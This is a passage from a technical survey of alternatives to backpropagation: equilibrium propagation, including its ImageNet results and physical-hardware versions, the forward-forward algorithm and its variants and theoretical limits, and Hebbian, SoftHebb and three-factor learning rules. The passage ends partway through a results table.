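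Laborieux and Zenke suggest that a complex activation could represent the strength and timing of a neuron's oscillation relative to a reference rhythm shared by the whole population. Brains have fast and slow rhythms, but nobody has shown that circuits use them to compute gradients. The reference rhythm would be a broadcast signal, so the rule would no longer be strictly local.

### Symmetry, settling and memory

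Equilibrium propagation does not solve the weight transport problem, because its theorem requires the connections between two neurons to have the same weight in both directions. Dale's principle rules this out whenever one neuron is excitatory and the other inhibitory, because their weights then have opposite signs. Montanari and colleagues point out that a Hopfield network with asymmetric weights may have no energy function. Such a network can still settle under some conditions, but the difference between its settled states need not be the gradient. In the toy network, if a feedback weight b replaces w2 during settling, the update to w1 in the limit of weak nudges becomes −η b e x, which is the feedback alignment update.

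Laborieux and colleagues trained a convolutional network with separate forward and feedback weights on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 75.47% with the existing rule for asymmetric networks. Aligning the two sets of weights with the Kolen–Pollack rule reduced the error to 13.15%, compared with about 9.5% for backpropagation.

Equilibrium propagation also requires the network to settle fully. Scellier and Bengio needed 20 steps in the free phase for a network with one hidden layer, 100 for two and 500 for three. They ran the nudged phase for only 4 to 8 steps, stopping once the error had had time to reach every layer. The theory calls for a single learning rate, but in the deepest network the rate had to be 64 times higher for the weights nearest the input than for those nearest the output. They suspected that imprecise settling was the cause. The input also has to stay constant while the network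 settles, whereas the input to a brain keeps changing.

Weak nudges make deep networks even harder to train, because a small change at the output can fade before it reaches the early layers. *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs* attributes the difficulty of training deeper networks to such vanishing gradients and proposes adding error signals partway through the network.

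The synapse must also compare two states that occur at different times. Scellier and Bengio suggest that it could do so without storing the first one, by changing continuously during the nudged phase:

dW_ij/dt ∝ d/dt [φ(s_i)φ(s_j)]

Adding up these changes as the network moves from the free state to the nudged one gives the required difference. They relate this to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a real synapse changes according to the relative timing of the two neurons' spikes. The synapse would still need a signal marking the start of the nudged phase, so that it did not also learn during the free phase.

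With the predictive-coding energy, the free state has no prediction errors and contributes nothing to the update, so one nudged state is enough. Choosing the sign of β at random for each example cancels, on average, the error from nudging in only one direction.

### From MNIST to small ImageNet

In the original 2016 experiments, networks with one to three hidden layers classified every MNIST training digit correctly and misclassified 2% to 3% of new digits. This error rate was close to that of similar networks trained with backpropagation.

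In 2021, Laborieux and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on how the gradient was estimated. One-sided nudging gave an error of 86.64%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. When the sign of the nudge was chosen at random, one of five runs failed and the other four averaged 12.61%. Centred nudging worked in every run and averaged 12.45%. Changing the loss from squared error to cross-entropy reduced this to 11.68%, compared with 11.12% for backpropagation through the steps of the settling process.

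In 2022, Laborieux and Zenke used equilibrium propagation to train a five-layer convolutional network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It reached 36.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 37.2% for a similar network trained by backpropagation. The backpropagation network used rectified linear units because smooth units had not given satisfactory results with that method. The equilibrium propagation runs used only two nudges per example, so they support the centred scheme with smooth units more than the full holomorphic method.

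### Full-size ImageNet

The largest test so far combines equilibrium propagation with the predictive-coding energy. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (June 2026), Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained VGG10, a plain ten-layer convolutional network, on 1.28 million images at 224 by 224 pixels. They believe this is the first result at this scale for either method.

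| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random sign | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |

A version with shortcut connections gave almost the same result, with a top-5 error of 13.32% compared with 12.1% for backpropagation. Both baselines are modest by current standards, but the 13.23% is lower than the 15.3% of AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012.

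The way the network settled was probably important. Kerjan and colleagues used a step size of 1, instead of the very small steps that had made errors fade in earlier predictive-coding networks, and updated the even-numbered layers before the odd-numbered ones. The error moved back two layers per iteration, and ten iterations were enough to settle. Updating all the layers at once did not work well. The total energy often rose as the network settled, so the network was not always finding a minimum. The theorem still applies because it only requires a state where the energy's slopes with respect to the activations are zero.

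They tested the other choices on VGG5, a smaller network. On CIFAR-100, nudging did about as well as partial clamping, which fixes the output a small part of the way toward the target. On the 32-pixel ImageNet, nudging with cross-entropy was clearly better than partial clamping or nudging with squared error, except when β was always positive. Choosing the sign of β at random or keeping it negative worked almost as well as the centred scheme.

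The toy network suggests why the sign of β matters. One-sided nudging there minimises L/(1 + β(1 + w2²)) instead of the loss L. When β is positive, the network can lower this quantity by making w2 larger, even if the prediction doesn't improve. When β is negative, a larger w2 raises the quantity. The quantity then stays above the true loss, so lowering it limits how large the loss can be. Kerjan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that always-negative nudging minimises such an upper bound in general.

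VGG5's accuracy barely changed as the nudging strength β varied from 0.0002 to 0.1, as long as the network had at least four iterations to settle. The choice of loss mattered far more than the choice between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation. On 32-pixel ImageNet, switching from squared error to cross-entropy lowered top-1 error from 70.8% to 60.0% with equilibrium propagation, and from 70.7% to 59.8% with backpropagation. Across four datasets and both losses, the two methods differed by at most about half a percentage point.

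This close agreement is expected because, with weak nudges, each layer's prediction error is almost exactly β times backpropagation's error signal, with the sign reversed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a settling network can reproduce backpropagation at this scale. It provides little evidence about whether large changes in activity before learning, as in prospective configuration, would help.

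The main practical drawback is slow training. Centred training took 12 times as long as backpropagation because every batch needed ten settling iterations for each of two nudges. Kerjan and colleagues expect better-optimised code to reduce the time, but each iteration would still have to go through every layer. On an ordinary GPU, the method offers no advantage over backpropagation in speed or accuracy.

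### Transformers and generative models

Most of these experiments classify images. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) extended the method to text by building an attention mechanism from modern Hopfield networks and placing it inside a network that settles to an equilibrium.

The theorem does not apply to the standard transformer because it has no energy function to minimize. The Energy Transformer, a variant, does similar computations by lowering a single global energy, but its original form is not directly compatible with equilibrium propagation. Høier, Kerjan and Scellier adapted it in *Training a Convergent Energy Transformer with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) so that the network settles to a state the learning rule can use. They found that, as with VGG10, the nudged state was not always a minimum of the energy. Both projects trained only networks much smaller than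 the language models used to test direct feedback alignment.

Some generative models need a different extension because their loss depends on the slope of the energy at a given point instead of on where the network settles. *FlowEqProp* (2026) introduces gradient equilibrium propagation, which builds a modified energy whose settled state encodes the slope of the original one, so that ordinary equilibrium propagation can train that slope. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies this method to generative image models at CIFAR scale.

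### Physical networks

The case for equilibrium propagation is stronger in hardware that settles by itself. In a network of resistors with fixed input voltages, the remaining voltages settle where the power lost as heat is lowest. Half of that power can serve as the energy E. Its slope with respect to one resistor's conductance g (how easily current flows through it) is half the square of the voltage V across that resistor, so the learning rule becomes

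Δg = (η/2β)(V² free − V² nudged)

Each resistor needs only its own voltage in the two states, and a small current at the outputs can supply the nudge. The symmetry requirement, which makes the method doubtful as a model of the brain, is met automatically in this kind of circuit because an ordinary resistor conducts equally well in both directions. The circuit can also settle very quickly, and Laborieux and Zenke cite times on the order of nanoseconds for future devices.

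Kerjan and colleagues list physical demonstrations of equilibrium propagation or close variants in resistor networks (2022 and 2024), memristor networks (2023), elastic networks (2024) and a D-Wave Ising machine (2024). All were very small. Memristors are components whose resistance depends on past current, and an Ising machine settles into low-energy arrangements of two-state units. *EPIC-CIM* (2026) proposes a way to train convolutional networks on a coherent Ising machine, which represents the units with pulses of light.

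The ImageNet result does not transfer directly to such devices. Kerjan and colleagues ran the experiment entirely on GPUs and say it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently implement the predictive-coding energy or its nudged phase. They still argue that if equilibrium propagation can train a ten-layer network on ImageNet, the poor scaling of simulated physical networks may come more from what those networks can compute than from the learning rule. Their argument is plausible, but the predictive-coding energy is an unusually easy case, since its free phase takes a single forward pass and leaves no errors. A physical network has to settle in both phases, with noise and imperfect components.

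## The forward-forward algorithm

In the forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the network runs forward twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. No error signal travels from higher layers to lower ones, so the algorithm doesn't need the feedback connections that equilibrium propagation uses to carry the nudge from the output to the hidden layers. Hinton was interested in the method partly as a model of the cortex and partly for "mortal computation", in which learned weights work only on the particular piece of hardware they were learned on.

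### How one layer learns

Real examples are positive and false ones are negative. A layer's goodness G is the sum of its squared activations:

G = Σ h_i²

The layer compares G with a threshold θ and converts the difference into a probability that the example is real:

p = σ(G − θ)

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If a layer has two units with activations of 1 and 2, its goodness is 1² + 2² = 5. With a threshold of 2, the probability is σ(5 − 2) = σ(3) ≈ 0.95.

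The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. In this case it is 0.05 if the example is positive and 3.05 if it is negative, so the layer learns much more from the example when its judgement is wrong. For rectified linear units, gradient descent on this loss gives

ΔW = 2η(1 − p) h xᵀ for a positive example

ΔW = −2ηp h xᵀ for a negative example

where x is the input to the layer. Each weight changes by the product of the activities at its two ends, multiplied by a factor that is the same for the whole layer. Here that factor is 0.09η for a positive example and −1.91η for a negative one.

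Every synapse needs a broadcast signal that depends on the layer's total goodness and on whether the data is real, so the rule is not strictly local. But this signal is only one number per layer, whereas direct feedback alignment sends every neuron its own mixture of output errors. The rule avoids weight transport, and a layer can update as soon as its own activations are ready. A brain would still need a source of false data and would have to alternate between false and real data.

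The network also needs to normalise activations between layers. Otherwise, once the first layer had learned to give positive examples larger activations, the second could separate the two kinds of data by overall size alone and would learn nothing new. Hinton therefore divided each layer's activation vector by its length, so that the next layer receives only the relative sizes of the activations. For example, (1, 2) has a goodness of 5 and (2, 4) has a goodness of 20, but both become (0.45, 0.89).

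### Labels and classification

Hinton trained a classifier by writing a label into the input, for example in a few pixels at the edge of an MNIST image. A positive example is an image with its correct label, and a negative example is an image with a wrong one. A layer can tell the two apart only by learning which labels go with which images.

To classify a new image, the network processes one copy of it for each possible label, adds up the goodness of its layers, and chooses the label with the highest total. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, point out that this multiplies the computation needed for classification by the number of classes, so ImageNet would require 1,000 forward passes per image. An alternative that takes less computation is to train a linear classifier on the hidden activations.

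*Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports that Hinton's networks reached 98.69% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they reached about 59%, which *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) puts about 35 points below convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. Some of that gap probably comes from the architecture, because Hinton's units took input from small patches of the image but did not share filters between positions. Hinton wrote that his method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well on several of his toy problems. He thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power consumption does not matter.

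Convolutional networks did not solve the problem by themselves. Gong and colleagues used the original algorithm to train VGG8, a plain eight-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Class predictions became progressively less accurate from the second layer to the seventh.

### Changing the negatives and the goodness

The original loss compares the goodness of each positive or negative example with the threshold. SymBa (2023) drops the threshold and trains each layer to give a positive example more goodness than its negative counterpart. Self-contrastive forward-forward (2025) creates examples without labels by pairing an image with itself for a positive example and with a different image for a negative one. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from the resulting features.

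Channel-wise competitive learning (2024) needs no false data. It divides the channels of each convolutional layer (the outputs of its filters) into one group per class, and trains the layer so that the correct class's group has the highest goodness. However, the groups get smaller as the number of classes grows. A layer with 512 channels has about 51 per class on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and fewer than one on ImageNet.

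DeeperForward (2025) builds on this approach but defines goodness as the average activation instead of the sum of squares. It also replaces Hinton's normalisation with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average and then rescales. This removes the goodness without discarding the rest of the signal. For example, the activations (1, 2) have an average of 1.5 and become (−0.5, 0.5) before rescaling. DeeperForward can train networks with 17 layers, but the number of channels it needs still grows with the number of classes.

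Another approach gives each layer its own small classifier, or head, and trains the layer with cross-entropy. Arild Nøkland and Lars Hiller Eidnes tested this in 2019, before Hinton's proposal. Each layer learns from all the wrong classes at once instead of from one false label at a time. But the error reaches the layer through the head's transposed weights, so the approach still requires weight transport on a small scale.

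### Adaptive spatial goodness encoding

Gong and colleagues replace the trained head with a fixed random one. Their method, adaptive spatial goodness encoding (ASGE), divides each channel's activation map into square patches and calculates the average squared activation in each patch. A fixed random matrix turns these goodness values into one score per class, and the layer learns to raise the score of the correct class. The error still passes through the transposed random matrix, but because the matrix is fixed, a feedback pathway would never have to track changes in it.

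Early layers have fewer channels but larger maps, so ASGE divides those maps into more patches. In VGG8, layers with 128, 256 and 512 channels use 16, 4 and 1 patches per channel, which gives 2,048, 1,024 and 512 goodness values. These numbers do not depend on the number of classes, so the layers can handle ImageNet without extra channels. A linear classifier makes the final prediction from the features of every layer except the first, and training it does not change those features. With ASGE, the accuracy of individual layers rises from the second to the seventh instead of falling.

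The best published accuracies on the two CIFAR datasets, as Gong and colleagues and Chen list them, are:

| Method | Main change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forward-forward | – | about 59% | – |
| SymBa | Direct comparison of goodness | 59.09% | 29.28% |
| Self-contrastive | Negatives from pairs of images | 80.75% | – |
| Channel-wise competitive | One group of channels per class | 78.11% | 51.23% |
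| DeeperForward | Average activation as goodness | 88.72% | 53.09% |
| ASGE | Goodness per patch, random class scores | 90.62% | 65.42% |

The networks also became deeper and mostly convolutional, so the rule accounts for only part of the improvement. Training time matters too, since DeeperForward's figure comes from 1,000 passes through the data with stronger image augmentation, while its main experiments reached 86.22%.

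On full-size ImageNet, ASGE reached 26.21% top-1 accuracy with the 11-layer VGG11. With VGG8 it reached 23.04%, about half of the 46.16% backpropagation reached on the same network. A ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels reached 51.58%. Gong and colleagues give no backpropagation result for that network, but ResNet-18s of ordinary width reached 67% to 70% with backpropagation in the experiments on learned feedback weights.

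ASGE keeps little of Hinton's rule, mainly that no error passes from one layer to another. It uses neither false data nor a threshold, and it gives every layer the correct label. Gong and colleagues say that training layers separately generally takes longer than backpropagation, and they have not yet tried the method on transformers.

### Synthetic tasks and real images

Chen built a stronger variant, DTG-FF, to test how well this kind of training scales. Like ASGE, it uses goodness per patch, but each layer also learns a scaling factor for its goodness. DTG-FF reached 91.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.28% on CIFAR-100. A network trained by backpropagation, with the same convolutional layers and training recipe plus a classifier at every layer, reached 93.73% and 73.21%. The gap was 2.40 points with ten classes and 5.93 with 100, and was almost the same in a second run.

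The trend reversed on synthetic tasks, where networks had to reproduce the class labels that a fixed random network assigned to random lists of 50 numbers. DTG-FF was 0.23 points behind the matched backpropagation network with five classes, but 2.00 points ahead with 50. With ten classes, it led by 0.84 points on the synthetic task and trailed by about 2.4 on photographs.

Chen's explanation is that extra classes in the synthetic task mainly add outputs, whereas extra classes of photographs also require finer distinctions, such as between oaks and maples. CIFAR-100 can be used to test this because each photograph has both a specific label (one of 100) and a broad one (one of 20). After 50 passes through the data, backpropagation led by 11.35 points on the specific labels and 7.99 on the broad ones. This supports the explanation only weakly, since the networks were still improving. By 400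 passes, the gap on the specific labels had shrunk by 5.42 points, more than the 3.36-point difference between the two gaps at 50 passes.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of blocking errors between layers, because the backpropagation network also had a different loss and trained classifiers. Chen also reports each network's best test result during training, which somewhat inflates all the accuracies.

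On 100 classes of ImageNet at full resolution, DTG-FF reached 49.4% accuracy. Chen sees this as evidence of a ceiling on real data and compares it with 75.6% for a ResNet-50 that learned its features by backpropagation without labels. However, the two networks have very different architectures. Another forward-forward variant, BiCovG, reached 73.01% on the same 100 classes with a 16-layer network, so 49.4% is not a ceiling for forward-forward methods in general.

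Updating each layer immediately should save memory. On small images, DTG-FF used 3.4% less memory than backpropagation and ran 9% faster. Chen then trained VGG11 on larger images using a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. DTG-FF used 7.90 GB and processed 138 images per second. With each batch split in half and the two gradients added, backpropagation used 4.18 GB and processed 157 images per second. It is an open question whether forward-forward would save more in much deeper networks or across several devices.

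### The error floor

Wu and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason why forward-forward does worse than backpropagation. They began with one layer learning from fixed inputs. Under their assumptions, its loss obeys

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*)

where L* is the lowest loss available near the starting weights and μ is a positive constant. The gradient can be small only when the loss is close to L*, so the layer cannot get stuck halfway. With a suitable learning rate, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

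When all the layers learn at once, each layer's inputs keep changing because the layers below it are also learning. Let V_k be the gap after k steps, averaged over the layers. Wu and colleagues prove that

V_k ≤ (1 − ημ/2)ᵏ V_0 + c e^(2ρ) β/μ²

Here c is a constant, β limits how abruptly the gradient can change, and ρ limits how strongly each block of the network amplifies changes in its input. The first term shrinks toward zero as training continues, but the second term, the error floor, does not. Raising ρ from 1 to 2 multiplies the error floor by about 7.4.

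The proof assumes that:

- activations stay bounded, and goodness changes smoothly with them
- a layer's loss is not too sensitive to changes in its input
- different training examples initially push the weights in sufficiently independent directions, which is likely in very wide layers
- the weights stay close to their starting values.

The last assumption is the most restrictive, and Wu and colleagues do not show that it holds during long training, when networks learn new features. The theorem also requires a threshold that rises on a set schedule and a residual network that divides each block's output by the number of layers.

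The formula gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the gap stays above zero. The floor also may not be permanent. The first layer's input never changes, so under the same assumptions that layer should eventually reach its lowest loss and stop changing. The second layer's input would then be stable too, and the same argument applies to each layer above it.

As evidence that the loss has a real floor, Wu and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 16 layers to separate two simple clusters of points. The loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then levelled off at a value that depended on the network's depth. But the step size shrank throughout the experiment, so it is hard to tell a permanent floor from very slow progress. Wu and colleagues say the theoretical question remains open.

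### Collapse with depth

The second explanation is that deep layers respond to every input in nearly the same way. Wu and colleagues use a layer's normalised activations to give every pair of inputs a similarity score, where 1 means that the layer responds to both in the same way. They prove that under certain conditions all these scores approach 1 exponentially with depth.

This would be especially harmful for forward-forward learning because its error signal always points along the layer's activations h. It is proportional to (1 − p)h for a positive example and −ph for a negative one. If h points in nearly the same direction for every input, the error signals differ only in sign and size. Backpropagation's error signal also depends on the output error, so two inputs with similar activations but different labels can still change the weights in different directions.

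Wu and colleagues measure this diversity with effective rank, which is 1 when all the error signals lie along one line and 10 when they spread evenly over ten independent directions. They subtract 1 from each layer's effective rank and add up the results. For forward-forward, the total stays below a fixed limit however deep the network is, while for backpropagation it grows in proportion to depth.

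Both sides of this comparison rest on strong assumptions. The collapse theorem treats each layer's weights as independent draws from the same distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one. It also assumes that the activations are already similar and that the layers tend to make them more similar. None of these conditions depends on the learning rule, so the same collapse could occur in a network before backpropagation trains it, but backpropagation, unlike forward-forward, could then correct it. The limit on forward-forward's diversity applies to goodness based on squared activations, not to local cross-entropy.

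For backpropagation, the proof assumes that the backward pass transforms errors in almost the same way for every input. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but they found that it became more accurate with depth in untrained networks with random inputs. The guarantee also requires each block to change the signal very little. Its lower limit on a layer's effective rank is the effective rank at the output multiplied by e^(−8r), where r caps the strength of each block. With ten classes, the output error has at most nine independent directions, so the lower limit exceeds 1 only if r is below about 0.27.

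Measurements in trained networks are consistent with the theory. In networks with three, six and nine convolutional layers, the effective rank of forward-forward's error signals in the last block stayed near 1 after early training, while backpropagation's was between about 6 and 9. These figures come from a single run of each network.

### Joining layers into blocks

An experiment on CIFAR-10 by Wu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that isolating layers hurts accuracy. They divided the same 12 convolutional layers into blocks of different sizes and trained each block to increase its goodness for correctly labelled images and reduce it for wrongly labelled ones. Gradients passed backward within blocks but not between them.

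| Arrangement | Accuracy | Mean effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 layers | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 layers | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 layers | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 layers | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 layers | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation on the classification loss | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Joining all 12 layers into one block closed almost four-fifths of the gap to backpropagation. That version uses backpropagation with goodness as the loss, so much of the remaining 7-point gap may come from the choice of loss. The experiment does not isolate the effect of how far gradients travel, because using larger blocks also reduces the number of goodness heads and separate optimisers. Effective rank does not fully track accuracy. Accuracy rose by 14 points when blocks grew from two layers to four, but effective rank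 barely changed.

In another test, Wu and colleagues spread every weight update evenly over all its available directions without changing its overall size. This raised forward-forward's accuracy in a three-layer network from 47.4% to 57.7% and backpropagation's from 77.6% to 79.0%. Concentrating updates in a few directions therefore seems to reduce forward-forward's accuracy somewhat, but spreading them out still left it about 21 percentage points behind backpropagation.

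### Does the gap widen with depth and scale?

Image experiments provide little evidence that forward-forward falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper. On CIFAR-10, the original rule reached 48.0% accuracy with three convolutional layers and 54.1% with nine, while backpropagation reached 79.3% and 86.1%, so the gap barely changed. Wu and colleagues found that in residual networks of 18 to 108 layers, forward-forward variants with label-based or self-contrastive negatives stayed between 29% and 42%, while backpropagation stayed above 95%.

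Local cross-entropy did much better than goodness, reaching 82.7% accuracy in the nine-layer network. AugLocal, which gives the early layers heads several layers deep, reached 86.7%, slightly above backpropagation, but gradients travel backward through those heads. In single runs on CIFAR-100 with strong data augmentation, backpropagation's lead over the best method with a supervised loss at each block shrank from 11.3 points at 18 layers to 7.8 at 108.

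The 31-point gap in Wu and colleagues' main three-layer benchmark may be largely due to the training settings. In a separate experiment with another three-layer convolutional network, they adjusted the threshold during training and limited the size of the gradients, and obtained 73.7% with the original rule and 76.0% with backpropagation.

For language models, there is clearer evidence that the gap widens with scale. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on web text. In the forward-forward version, each layer learned to distinguish the true next token from a few random ones. In the local cross-entropy version, each block had its own head to predict the next token from the whole vocabulary. The perplexities were:

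| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward's perplexity was 3.7 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest. Increasing the model size from 51 million to 124 million parameters did not improve forward-forward's perplexity. Part of the gap may come from the training objective, because perplexity depends on the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, but each layer learned only to reject a few random alternatives.

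Local cross-entropy does not have that disadvantage, but its perplexity rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times backpropagation's. The comparison favored local cross-entropy, since the extra heads brought its largest model to 587 million parameters. All the models trained on the same 50 million tokens, and the largest ones went through them about 50 times, so the results may not hold for models trained mostly on new text.

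## Hebbian rules and reward-modulated plasticity

A forward-forward layer needs a signal that marks its input as real or false. Hebbian rules in their simplest form need no signal from beyond the two neurons that a synapse connects. The usual formula for Hebb's 1949 proposal is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is the activity of the receiving one. Contrastive Hebbian learning and predictive coding use similar products, but there the target has already influenced one of the two factors. Hebb's rule uses no target.

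### Oja's rule and the first principal component

Hebb's rule makes weights grow without limit, because a larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger update. In a single linear unit with y = wx, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each example increases the weight by 10%. A weight of 0.5 therefore reaches about 1.3 after 10 examples and about 6,900 after 100.

In 1982, Erkki Oja proposed a correction that keeps the unit's list of weights, w, at a length of 1. Suppose that w has this length and that y = w·x. A Hebbian step changes w to w + ηyx, which has a length of about 1 + ηy² when η is small. Dividing by this length is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy², and leaving out terms in η² gives Oja's rule:

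Δw = η y (x − y w)

The new term weakens each synapse in proportion to its own strength, so the rule remains strictly local.

Oja's rule finds the first principal component of the inputs, which is the direction in which they vary most. To see why, assume that the inputs average zero, and let C be their covariance matrix, the average of x xᵀ. The average update is then η(Cw − vw), where v = wᵀCw is the variance of the output. Along each eigenvector of C, multiplying by C only rescales by a number λ, the variance of the inputs in that direction. The part of w that lies along eigenvector i, written c_i, therefore changes at the rate

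dc_i/dt = (λ_i − v) c_i

The same v applies to every direction, so the ratio c_2/c_1 changes exponentially at the rate λ_2 − λ_1. If λ_1 is the largest variance, every other component of w shrinks toward zero relative to c_1. Once only c_1 remains, v equals λ_1c_1², so c_1 stops changing when it reaches 1 or −1.

For example, suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Their variance is 1.8 in the direction where they rise and fall together, and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A unit that initially responds only to the first input, with weights (1, 0), ends with weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

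### Competition, sliding thresholds and spike timing

If every unit in a layer followed Oja's rule independently, they would all learn the same component. Terence Sanger's 1989 version avoids this by subtracting what earlier units already represent, so that each unit learns the next component. Another solution is competition between units. In hard winner-take-all competition, only the most active unit moves its weights toward the input, so different units specialise in different patterns. Inhibitory connections between neighbouring neurons could produce this competition in the cortex.

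The BCM rule, which Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro published in 1982, controls growth with a sliding threshold θ:

Δw = η x y (y − θ)

Active synapses strengthen when the unit's output y is above a threshold θ and weaken when it is below. The threshold follows the recent average of y², so it rises faster than the output. If the output stays at 2, θ climbs toward 4, and the weights start to fall once θ passes 2. With varied inputs, the unit tends to become selective, responding strongly to a few patterns and weakly to the rest.

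Spike-timing-dependent plasticity replaces the product of activities with the time Δt from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) otherwise

With τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds between the input and the spike gives 61% of the maximum strengthening, and a gap of 40 milliseconds gives 14%. The rule strengthens inputs that may have helped cause a spike and weakens those that arrived too late to do so.

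### What a rule without an error signal misses

None of these updates contains the target, so the hidden layer learns the same weights whatever the labels are. Suppose a set of images varies mainly in brightness, with a variance of 9, and slightly in the strength of a faint stripe, with a variance of 1. A hidden unit that follows Oja's rule learns brightness. If the label depends only on the stripe, this unit gives the output layer no useful information. Backpropagation would learn the stripe for this task and brightness for a task whose labels depend on brightness.

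A Hebbian layer can therefore help with a task only when the prominent patterns in the data are useful for it. Prominent patterns in photographs often are useful, and a wide layer can keep many of them at once. Deep networks are harder to train this way because the lower layers also receive no information about which features the higher layers need. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this inability to coordinate weights across layers as a basic limit of Hebbian and spike-timing rules.

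### SoftHebb

The best-known attempt to build deep networks this way is SoftHebb. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), the hidden layers learn without labels, errors or any signal from higher layers. The units in a layer compete through a softmax, which turns their summed inputs u into shares that add up to 1:

y_k = e^(u_k/τ) / Σ e^(u_l/τ)

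With τ = 1, two units with summed inputs of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Each weight then follows a rule close to Oja's:

Δw_ik = η y_k (x_i − u_k w_ik)

Every unit except the most active one applies this update with its sign reversed, which pushes its weights away from the current input. Timoleon Moraitis and colleagues developed the theory in *SoftHebb* (2021), where a single layer infers the hidden causes of its input and, under certain assumptions, lowers the cross-entropy loss without seeing labels. The loss can fall this way only if the classes match structure already present in the inputs.

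The deep version uses convolutional layers. Each layer halves the width and height of the image and has four times as many filters as the one before. The layers train one at a time, with a single pass through the data, and then stay fixed. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from the top layer's features.

On CIFAR-10, a SoftHebb network with three hidden layers reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for backpropagation. The hidden layers learned something useful, since a single SoftHebb layer reached 71.1%, compared with 63.9% for random filters and 62.7% for hard winner-take-all. Accuracy depended heavily on the network's design, and in fully connected networks, adding a second layer lowered it from 43.9% to 32.9%.

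SoftHebb has an advantage when labels are scarce. On STL-10, a set of photographs with few labelled examples, it reached 76.2%, compared with 74.5% for backpropagation on the labelled images alone. Methods that use backpropagation without labels have reached over 91% with larger networks.

On ImageNet, SoftHebb with five hidden layers reached 27.3% top-1 accuracy, about twice the 14.0% reached with random filters. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, reran the method and got 26.1%, while backpropagation reached 58.8% on the same architecture. The gap between SoftHebb and backpropagation was 6.6 points in their CIFAR-10 test and almost 33 on ImageNet. It may be larger on ImageNet because telling 1,000 categories apart depends on finer details than the most prominent patterns capture.

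Later Hebbian methods have improved only modestly on SoftHebb's CIFAR-10 accuracy. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports 81.1% without labels, and a larger gain on Tiny ImageNet, from 34.1% to 40.3%. *NM-Hebb* (2025) reports that Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón matched backpropagation baselines by combining the BCM rule with competition. However, Hua and colleagues list only 76.0% on CIFAR-10 for BCM with hard winner-take-all, so those baselines may have been weak.

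Using labels to train hidden layers does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns a class to every hidden neuron and uses the correct class and the strongest wrong one to decide which connections to strengthen or weaken. It reached 80.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as SoftHebb, which trains its hidden layers without labels.

### Adding a third signal

A three-factor rule multiplies the Hebbian product by another signal M:

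Δw = η M x y

In the brain, M could be a chemical such as dopamine, whose release seems to track the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Hua and colleagues cite experiments in which dopamine determined whether a synapse changed, and others in which it reversed the direction of the change. Inhibitory neurons could also control whether synapses change. Etter describes a cortical circuit in which one group of inhibitory cells silences another group that normally blocks plasticity in the dendrites of pyramidal neurons.

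A single broadcast number cannot assign credit precisely. Suppose two equally active hidden units feed the correct output, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1, and the network gives the wrong answer. A negative M weakens the inputs to both units, even though the first was raising the correct output. Etter considers such global signals unlikely to be the main source of credit assignment and suggests that they work with more specific feedback.

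Hua and colleagues show how much a specific third signal can add. In their method, a competitive version of Oja's rule sets the size of each weight change, and the sign of backpropagation's gradient sets its direction. The accuracies below come from the architecture designed for SoftHebb.

| Dataset | SoftHebb | Hebbian size, gradient sign | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
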